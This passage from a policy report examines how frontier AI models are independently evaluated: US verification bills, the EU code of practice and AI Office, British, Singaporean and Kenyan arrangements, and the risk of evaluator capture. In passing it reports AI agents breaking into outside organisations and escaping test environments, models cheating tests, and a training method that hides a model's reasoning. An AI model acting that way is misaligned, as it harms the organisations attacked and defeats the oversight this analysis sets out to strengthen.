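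The prospects for any of them are uncertain. Duball reported in September that Congress was at an impasse, that Trump still opposed federal legislation, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called agreement "elusive".

### How a full IVO system would work

The laws and bills create parts of an IVO system. Kalkar and colleagues describe what a complete system would need, and the hospital's purchase shows how that system would work.

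The IVO would first write a plan that names the system and version, the patients affected, the methods and the evidence it needs. A public oversight body would check that the request for evidence was proportionate and would vet the IVO's security. A developer that refused to hand something over would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. The IVO would then test the system and report which parts passed, which failed and which it could not judge for lack of information.

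The developer could correct the faults and have the system tested again. If the developer disputed a technical finding, a panel of other IVOs would review it, much as British financial regulators can order an expert review of a bank. The hospital would get the findings relevant to its own wards without the developer's trade secrets, and the public would get a short statement of the scope, result and limits.

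SB 813 provides for the oversight body but leaves out the arbitration, the panel and the public statement. The arbitration seems the most serious omission, because it would give an IVO some power against a developer that holds all the information. Kalkar and colleagues quote Smith, McKenzie and Jones, who surveyed opinion on IVOs and wrote that an IVO that sees only what the developer shows it would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

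### For and against licensing private bodies

One main reason for governments to license private evaluators is that few people can test a frontier model well, and most of them work for developers or for organisations such as METR and Apollo. An agency that recruited its own staff would have to compete for these people with some of the best-paying employers in the world. Licensing private evaluators would let the agency use their skills without hiring them.

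The other reason is that an IVO can change its tests as soon as somebody finds a new way for models to cheat, whereas a regulator that has written a test into a rule usually has to consult before amending it. A mistake by one IVO is also more likely to be noticed when there are several.

The American evidence that licensing is fast is mixed so far. The six companies set themselves a deadline for hiring an auditor only in early December, two months after they signed the Accord. California gave itself almost 16 months just to write the rules for designating auditors, and Illinois audits begin in 2028. Licensing may speed up later changes to the tests, but it has been slow to start.

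The argument against relying on private evaluators is that voters cannot remove their directors if they decide badly how much risk the public should accept. Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would have the state attorney general license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and let each one choose which risks to assess. A company worried about its data security could look for an IVO that doesn't examine it. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria for what needs an evaluation, and they oppose letting IVOs determine which risks justify government action.

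The US Constitution may also limit the idea. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it accepted a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy because the company advised the Federal Communications Commission, which kept the final say. On this reasoning, a federal law that had IVOs report their findings to the Commerce Department would probably be safe, but one that automatically kept a model off the market when an IVO refused to approve it would be more open to challenge.

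The Great American AI Act draft would protect independent verification organizations (IVOs) from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small evaluator might refuse to test the riskiest models, since a single disaster could bankrupt it. But the draft would also protect an IVO that carelessly skipped half its tests, because carelessness isn't wilful. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance would instead leave evaluators with some reason to be careful.

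The objection about public power applies much less to California's law than to Ohio's bill, and hardly at all to an evaluator that only reports facts. An IVO can measure how often a model omits an allergy, and the state can set the acceptable rate and decide what happens if the model exceeds it. Respondents to the survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones seem to have wanted this kind of mix, since they rated IVOs combined with other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. The American proposals that would let a public body block a model are compatible with private testing, but they all depend on Congress, and private testing is going ahead without it.

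## How do the European Union, Britain, Singapore and Kenya divide the work?

The European Union can order a developer to withdraw a large model, but it has a short public record of testing such models. Britain has one of the world's most experienced state testing institutes, but the institute has no power to stop a release. Singapore is building a market for private testers, and Kenya has helped design international tests that other countries ran.

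### Following a standard or a code in Europe

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties, and companies can show that they meet them by following more detailed documents. Makers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, can use harmonised standards from JTC 21, the European AI standards committee. Developers of large models can use the code of practice that independent chairs wrote for the European Commission.

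A harmonised standard has a stronger legal effect than the code, because authorities must presume that a company following the standard complies with the law. The Act reserves this presumption for standards, although CSET (2025) describes the code as offering it too. Developers may "rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard covers the same duties, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the code an "adequate voluntary tool" for doing so.

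Following the code doesn't create a presumption that a developer has met its duties, so the Commission can still act if it thinks the developer's tests missed a serious risk. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard for such tests, the Commission would have to show why that wasn't enough. No harmonised standard covers these duties yet, so for now the code is the easiest route.

Signing still saves a developer some trouble. A company that doesn't sign has to prove by other means that it complies, and Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that non-signers can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

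The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, and xAI signed only in part. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, so many of the 21 do not need it. Its chairs assumed it would cover five to 15 companies worldwide.

### What the code requires of outside evaluators

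Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the EU's main rule on third-party evaluation of large models. Signatories must run their own tests and also have independent outsiders evaluate a model for each serious risk. The code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience of testing models, keep their own systems secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. In return, the developer must give them:

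- suitable access to the model, which can include its written reasoning, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards
- relevant information, such as earlier test results and details of the training data
- enough time, with at least 20 business days as the example for most risks
- enough computing power and engineering support to repeat tests and fix faults in them.

The developer may not store or analyse the test inputs and outputs unless the evaluators agree. This makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

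An evaluator counts as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. The definition doesn't forbid payment, but the code doesn't specify how much of its income an evaluator can earn from a developer and still be independent. A share of 2% is probably acceptable and 60% probably isn't.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises large models, is trying to fill that gap with a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the experts' suggestions included changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026)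 specifies that these requirements are for evaluators that developers engage, not for experts the Commission may appoint itself.

### Two exemptions

A developer can skip the outside evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this judgement itself, and three conditions apply:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
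- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on quick tests of its general abilities and of the dangerous ability.
- It knows of no other difference that is likely to increase the risk materially.

Very small gains in ability don't count if they leave the risk about the same. The developer must also know the reference model well, which usually means having built it.

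This exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. A developer cannot use it for a new flagship model that clearly outscores all its earlier releases, and such models probably need outside evaluation most. But a model can serve as a reference because it was on sale before the code came out in July 2025, provided that the developer has no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model could therefore avoid outside evaluation because it resembles an old one that no outsider evaluated. A model may also score low on the quick tests because the testers did not draw out its full abilities.

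The other exemption is for developers that "fail to appoint" a qualified evaluator. They must have started looking early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and must promptly notify any evaluators they identify. If they still can't find one, they can go ahead without an external evaluation, but must take the extra uncertainty into account when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

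While the chairs were drafting the code, the think tank interface proposed a similar rule, with outside assessment by default and an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody. It argued that a firm rule would give new evaluators the confidence to enter the market. The final code kept the four weeks but added the exemption for similar models, which reduces the demand those evaluators would depend on. The code's phrase "fail to appoint" is also looser than "cannot find". A developer that offered a low fee or an impossible timetable might fail to appoint anyone, and the AI Office would have to judge whether it had really tried.

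The first draft, from November 2024, was broader and vaguer. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models* quotes a clause under which signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". The clause contained neither exemption, but it didn't specify how much testing was sufficient, how long evaluators would get or what they could see. The Decoder pointed out that the Act itself asks only for internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". Developers can avoid external testing more easily under the final version, but evaluators get much better terms when the requirement applies.

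### What the AI Office can do itself

The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers over large models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model to evaluate it, and it can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph puts the 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

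Under the Act, the office is meant to use these powers in stages, normally starting with a request for information. If the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal technical talks with developers as "a first tool of choice", with the formal powers in reserve.

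Detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, had welcomed the draft's broad access provisions, which covered the model's weights, the computers that run it and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. With such access, the AI Office could do work that METR and Apollo can do only with a developer's permission.

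The office began to use its powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, listed "external evaluation" among the subjects of the requests.

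The case may also test whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Many of the Act's duties concern models that a company puts on the market, and a model still in testing may not count as one. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts are unsure how far the EU's powers reach.

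Staffing also limits the office. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. A team of 36 could examine a few models closely, but probably not every important release from a dozen developers. The office will therefore depend heavily on the evaluators that developers hire under Appendix 3.5, which makes its scoring system more important than it may seem.

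### High-risk systems in Europe

Article 43 of the EU's AI Act will let most providers of high-risk AI assess their own systems, including software for hiring or marking exams. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the main exception. Their providers need a "notified body", an assessor approved by a member state, unless they fully follow harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as lifts and many medical devices, is assessed as part of that approval.

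These rules will not apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, according to the Council of the EU. The law that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before they were due to start.

The hospital's discharge-letter software might never need an outside assessment under these rules, because a program that only rewords ward notes may not count as a medical device. One that also recommends a dose probably would, and a notified body would then have to assess it for that use. The AI Office would still supervise the underlying model.

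### Britain: a state laboratory and a private market

In Britain, the state's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models for the gravest dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Private firms that sell "assurance", the government's term for independent checks on AI, handle more ordinary questions like the hospital's.

The institute owes much of its reputation to the way it hires. It has recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although, as the chairs of the EU's safety chapter remarked, it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The chairs held it up as a model for Brussels. The institute employs its own headhunters, who have travelled to California to meet candidates, makes offers quickly and pays technical staff far more than government usually does.

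A developer can therefore refuse the institute access, or release a model whatever the institute finds. Being unable to fine developers may also help the institute get access, because they have less to fear from it. The AI Office may find developers less open now that anything they show it could lead to a penalty. Neither body has published enough about its dealings with developers for outsiders to compare the two approaches fairly.

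The British government's 2025 roadmap for the private AI assurance market postponed accrediting assurance firms and focused first on individual assessors. It proposed a group of industry and professional bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assessors need and decide what information companies should give them. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

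The market has developed somewhat since then. BSI, for example, tests language models. But the state and private parts of the British system are poorly connected. The hospital cannot ask the institute to certify a model, and a private firm that tests the hospital's software has no right to see the institute's unpublished results.

Britain also hopes that assurance will become a successful industry itself. This gives the government a reason to want many assessments, but not necessarily strict ones. If the fund were judged by how many firms it helped to grow, for example, a firm that passed nearly every client could look like a good investment.

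### Singapore: testing the finished application

Singapore's government built testing tools first and then encouraged firms to use them. IMDA, the agency that develops the country's digital industry, set up the AI Verify Foundation in 2023 to maintain open-source tools for testing AI. The foundation's premier members help set its direction. The original ones were IMDA itself, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, a company created by the state investor Temasek. So companies that sell AI help guide a body that produces tests for it, although anyone can inspect the code.

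In the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, the foundation and IMDA paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that were using generative AI. The firms tested whole applications and not just the models inside them. The organisers drew four main lessons, all of which would apply to the hospital:

- The use decides which risks matter. The hospital should worry more about a missing allergy than about whether the model can be tricked into swearing.
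- Suitable test data rarely exists beforehand. Doctors would have to help write realistic ward notes, including awkward ones.
- Testers should look at the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. A letter may omit an allergy because the software never retrieved that page of the patient's record.
- Another language model can mark the answers, but people need to check its marking.

The international tests described below support the last of these lessons. In one exercise, the software that marked the answers differed from human markers in more than 5% of cases for six of the ten languages tested, and in 18.9% of cases for Japanese.

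The organisations in the pilot volunteered, so the pilot is a poor guide to how a company would respond if a tester it had not chosen found a serious fault. Different pairs also tested different things, which suited each organisation but would not help a buyer compare two products.

Singapore has since worked on making results more comparable. In 2026 it announced its accreditation programme for testing firms and proposed the international standard for benchmarking and red teaming. No law requires the hospital to use an accredited firm, but the programme would give it a list to choose from. Singapore can hardly match American and Chinese developers at building large models, but it may have a better chance of producing test reports that foreign buyers accept.

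### Kenya: designing a test without running it

Kenya belongs to the international network of government AI testing institutes, along with the EU, Britain and Singapore. The most detailed account of Kenya's role is in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which covers twelve African evaluation projects and the network's three published joint exercises.

They distinguish between two kinds of control. "Design authority" means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. "Infrastructure authority" means controlling the computers, data, money and access to models without which nobody can run the test. An evaluator may have one and lack the other:

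| Who controls the design? | Who controls the resources? | Name for the arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others, at least in part | Others | Extractive collaboration | Kenya's institute in the joint exercises |
| The evaluator | Others | Dependent innovation | AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages |
| Others | The evaluator | Execution without design | The EU AI Office in the 2025 exercise on agents |
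| The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Constrained independence | Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation working on speech recognition |

Kenya's role grew from one exercise to the next. In February 2025, Singapore tested two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. Kenyan staff marked the answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In July 2025, for an exercise on AI agents, they created ten new tasks on regional risks of fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and led the analysis with its own scoring guides.

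Adan and colleagues counted what each institute did over the three exercises, starting with a pilot in November 2024:

| Institute | Exercises it led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Canada's zeros suggest poverty is not the whole explanation. Canada and Kenya may both have agreed to specialise in languages and analysis, and the published reports may also omit some of their work.

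The arrangement still limits Kenya's ability to test new models by itself. If a developer released a new model next month, Kenyan banks might want to know whether it writes more convincing phishing messages in Kiswahili than the last one. Kenya's institute wrote suitable tasks but has no documented right to rerun the exercise with the same tools. It would have to ask Singapore for help or find its own computers, access to the model and scoring method.

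The scoring method may be the hardest of these to replace. In the exercise on agents, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scorer. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of work caused the errors.

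Among the twelve African projects, evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. Only two projects, Sunbird's and a study of sentiment in tweets by South African universities, reached a high level, and both teams controlled the resources as well as the design. The link between resources and independence is partly true by definition, because the study of the twelve projects counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The sample is also small and includes only projects with good public records. The finding is therefore more useful as a description of what evaluators lack than as proof of a general law.

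Independent work sometimes cost little. Sunbird needed about 20 hours on high-end processors, which a foundation grant paid for, and the South African team used university computers and some paid cloud services. A Spanish study of fetal ultrasound scans ran on a single ordinary graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for that study but had no documented part in its design or analysis, and a shortage of computers cannot explain their limited role. Testing a leading model as an agent on long tasks would cost far more than any of these projects.

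The source of the money matters as well as the amount. Several African teams relied on free credits from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. None of the company schemes in the study renews automatically, so a team must apply again, sometimes to the developer whose model it has just criticised. A foundation can also decline to renew a grant, but it has less reason to mind if a model performs badly.

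Taking part in a joint exercise is therefore not enough for a country that wants its own judgement. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and directly receive computing power and access to the models. Participants should also be free to publish separately and keep the tools they helped build. Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power.

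Kenya could start by testing models that developers publish for download, because a developer cannot take back copies already on Kenyan computers. For closed models, a paid contract with a fixed term would be safer than free credits. The developer could still refuse to sign, and Kenya is a much smaller market to lose than the EU.

### Who tests, who pays and who can refuse

| | Who tests | Who pays | Who can refuse a product |
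|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers, the evaluators they hire and the AI Office | Developers for their own tests, the public for the AI Office's | The Commission can have a model withdrawn; other authorities deal with high-risk systems |
| Britain | The AI Security Institute and private firms | The public for the institute, customers for private firms | Nobody for a model as such; regulators of particular products, such as medical devices |
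| Singapore | Mainly private firms, with tests by the state's own institute | Mostly the companies that want the test; the public for shared tools | As in Britain |
| Kenya | Foreign institutes, in joint exercises to which Kenya contributes tasks | Each institute for its own staff, the leading ones for running the models | The joint exercises give nobody this power |

None of the four requires official approval before a large model is released. The Commission comes closest, but it would normally act after a model was already on sale, when companies and hospitals might depend on it. Withdrawing the model then would harm its users as well as its developer, so the Commission may hesitate to do so except in the worst cases.

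The bodies could make up for some of one another's weaknesses. If the British institute found a serious danger and told the AI Office, the office could demand documents from the developer and run its own tests on the model. CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train separate versions of such expensive models for different markets, so a change made for Europe could also reach users in Kenya. That would help with the dangers on the EU's list, but much less with a model that gives bad medical advice in Kiswahili, which European authorities have little reason to look for.

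## Do AI companies control the bodies that evaluate them?

Most evaluations of leading models happen because the developer agrees to them, so developers have some control over nearly all of them. A developer often chooses its evaluator, decides what the evaluator can see, and can remove passages from the report. It is much harder to show that this control has changed evaluators' conclusions.

An evaluator has a conflict of interest if it stands to gain or lose from what it finds. The conflict distorts a finding only if the evaluator would have reported something different without it. Conflicts are common, and many people who have them report honestly. An evaluator is captured once it generally serves the developers it is meant to check. A claim of capture is therefore convincing only if there is evidence about the evaluator's findings as well as its relationships with developers.

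### Six routes to capture

The simplest way for a developer to get a good result is to choose the evaluator. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing a bad model. If the developer quietly hires all five and publishes only the best result, it has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.9^5), even though all five evaluators are honest.

Developers influence the evaluators they pay mainly through the prospect of future business. An evaluator that expects $10 million of further work from a developer may lose it by failing a model, but if it is too lenient, it loses money only if people find out. If discovery would cost it $50 million in other business and is 10% likely, the expected loss is $5 million, so leniency is more profitable. That changes once the chance of discovery exceeds 20%. For AI models the chance may well be lower than that, because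 rare failures are hard to notice and even harder to trace to a careless test.

Evaluators that refuse payment can still depend on developers for access. An organisation that studies unreleased models can get them only from the developer, so it loses much of its research if the developer stops inviting it. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer controls the terms whether it invites evaluators or pays them. It can also set a deadline too short for anyone to reach a confident conclusion.

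A developer that can edit the report has a more direct way to influence readers. It can leave the conclusion unchanged but remove the evidence for a warning, which makes the warning much easier to dismiss.

The developer can also narrow the scope of an evaluation. An evaluator that agrees to study only biological weapons can report its findings honestly and still omit drug allergies. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the American focus on catastrophic risks puts the developers' agenda ahead of more common harms, and that the evaluation system can look independent while evaluators work largely on developers' terms. This criticism is only partly fair, because some evaluators chose to focus on these risks themselves. METR, for example, describes its mission as helping the world avoid "catastrophic mistakes".

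Evaluators and developers may share beliefs like these because they recruit from the same small group and have the same friends and sometimes the same funders. This is the least visible way for developers to influence evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two and warned of an ideological "monoculture". Even when nobody intends harm, an evaluator who respects a developer's engineers may accept an explanation that a stranger would have checked. Forensic scientists have had to develop safeguards against the same problem, because skill and good intentions did not protect them from bias.

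### What happened to credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies are the standard example of what can go wrong when the assessed party pays. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, investors paid for these grades by subscribing to the agencies' publications. The agencies then began to charge the borrowers, or issuers, under a model called issuer-pays.

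In the 2000s, credit rating agencies earned more and more from rating securities that banks assembled from thousands of home loans. A bank could show a planned deal to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade. Banks also knew the agencies' models, so they could adjust a deal until it just qualified for triple-A, the top grade. Moody's revenue from such products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. In 2006, Moody's gave a triple-A grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of that year's triple-A mortgage securities.

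The downgrades don't prove that fees distorted the grades. The agencies also relied on data from years of rising house prices, and many investors who received no fees from banks made the same mistake. Better evidence comes from the 1970s, because Moody's began charging issuers a few years before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. While investors still paid S&P, its grades were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched to charging issuers in 1974, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's grades rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

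Griffin and Tang (2012) found something similar much closer to the crisis. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, they examined 916 complex debt securities and found that a leading agency often gave the top grade to a larger part of a deal than its own model supported. The deals with the largest adjustments to the model's result later suffered the worst downgrades. The case against the rating agencies therefore rests on evidence of distorted ratings as well as an obvious conflict of interest.

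The comparison between credit ratings and AI evaluations is useful but imperfect, and the differences make AI evaluation look better in some ways and worse in others. Regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, so a triple-A grade was valuable even to a buyer who doubted it. AI evaluations have hardly any such legal force yet, which should weaken the demand for lenient ones. That could change if more states give audited companies protection in court.

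Access is a bigger problem for AI evaluators than for credit rating agencies. An agency could grade an ordinary company's bonds from public accounts without the company's permission, but an outsider needs a developer's permission to study its internal monitoring. A leading developer can therefore put pressure on an evaluator by threatening to withhold access, even if it pays the evaluator nothing.

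Bad credit ratings also became visible when borrowers defaulted, because researchers could compare each grade with the outcome. Nobody keeps a similar record of outcomes for language models, so a lenient evaluator might go unnoticed for much longer.

An evaluator also depends more on each client when it has few of them. A rating agency with thousands of corporate clients could lose one without much harm, but a few large banks arranged much of the mortgage business, so losing one of them would have hurt more. AI evaluation is more like the mortgage business, because only about half a dozen American companies build the most advanced models.

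### Two disputes about benchmarks

People in AI were already arguing about developers' influence over evaluation before anyone proposed embedding evaluators. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Earlier models had scored under 2%.

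Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. In January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that the group should have been more open. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3.

When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored only about 10%, lower than in OpenAI's own test. The lower score doesn't confirm the suspicion that OpenAI had used the answers, because OpenAI's December test used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different set of problems.

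Epoch's main change was to withhold some problems from OpenAI, which allows a fairly direct check of whether access to the problems raised its models' scores. In a harder set that Epoch added later, OpenAI could see 28 problems and their solutions, and Epoch withheld 20. In January 2026, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. If OpenAI had trained the model on the answers, one would expect it to do better on the problems OpenAI could see. FrontierMath involved a serious conflict of interest that was badly disclosed, but no one has shown that it distorted a score.

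The evidence is stronger for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

This helps a developer even if the versions are all equally good. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. A small developer that submits one model gets no such advantage. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data on users' questions and votes, while 83 openly downloadable models together received about 30%. Developers could use these data to train models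 that appeal to the site's visitors.

The result could be misleading, as it was with Llama 4. Meta publicised second place for an "experimental" version it had tuned for conversation, but the version it released ranked about thirty places lower.

LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that private testing was open to all developers and that it had already published its policy, and it disputed some of the calculations. Cohere, a competing developer, employed several of the people who wrote the paper, so the critics also had a conflict of interest, though that doesn't affect the arithmetic. After the Llama 4 episode, LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It kept private testing, however, and later in 2025 it became a company and began to sell evaluations to developers, which added a financial conflict of interest.

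### Anthropic's paid evaluator

The commitments of September 2026 extended issuer-pays, in which a company pays its own evaluator, to the most advanced models. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

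Anthropic pays for this directly. In the same announcement, it said that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or government, but that neither source existed yet. That is candid and probably true for now, but a company that holds this view could also pay into a fund that someone else controls.

Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer. According to Stanciuc, no other organisation has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Accenture therefore has good reason to want a safe product, but it may not want to publish a finding that worries its own clients. It isn't a third party under ISO's definition, because it has a user's interest in the product. The arrangement would also fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators do no other significant business with the developer.

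Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. The firm as a whole therefore has little reason to risk its reputation. But the people who run the new evaluation practice may depend on Anthropic for most of their work. The auditor Arthur Andersen approved misleading accounts from the energy company Enron, which also provided less than 1% of its revenue.

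Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's test of independence, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture passes depends on whether one looks at the firm or the practice. So far Accenture has a clear conflict of interest, but nobody appears to have identified a finding that it softened.

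### The argument over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But in the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

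The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. One of the sources told Reuters that the companies were considering having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Both measures would protect secrets but reduce independence. Employees may speak less freely if a colleague is taking notes. A ban on working for two developers at once would make each evaluator more dependent on its one host, and few other organisations are qualified to take the evaluator's place. The ban cannot have covered whole organisations in the end, because METR now has agreements with both companies.

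Another source told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge the risk. For example, a new training method might explain both why a model is better than its rivals and why it hides its reasoning. Both companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations and possible stock market listings, which gives each a strong reason to remove passages containing such information.

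### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team's six members had received the hardware, workspace and permissions Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic had no right to veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

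The first big test came three weeks later with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much faster Anthropic's research has become now that AI does some of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR kept the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. These staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

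METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It also published the lower figure of 1.4 that it got when it included other developers' models in the measurement.

Readers could not check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It did both, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

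Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That explanation is more plausible here than usual, because evidence about how a company does its research so quickly would help a rival do the same. Someone who fears a race between AI companies might even want that evidence kept secret. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which passages were removed for which reason.

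Amodei's promise covered "key findings", so Anthropic can fairly say it kept its word. The public got METR's conclusion but had to trust METR about most of the evidence behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted the redactions but still treated the report as important evidence, and wrote that it had led many people to expect faster progress. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also found the central result significant but noted that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

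That limit may seem inconsistent with Anthropic's promise of employee-like access. One explanation is that METR had been working at Anthropic for two months before the company announced the wider access, so the November report is a poor test of it. Later assessments should show whether the access matches what Anthropic described.

Nothing published so far shows that the redactions changed METR's conclusion. It is also unclear which way Anthropic would have wanted to change it, because a finding of rapid progress alarms people who worry about losing control of AI but may please investors.

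### A figure just below two

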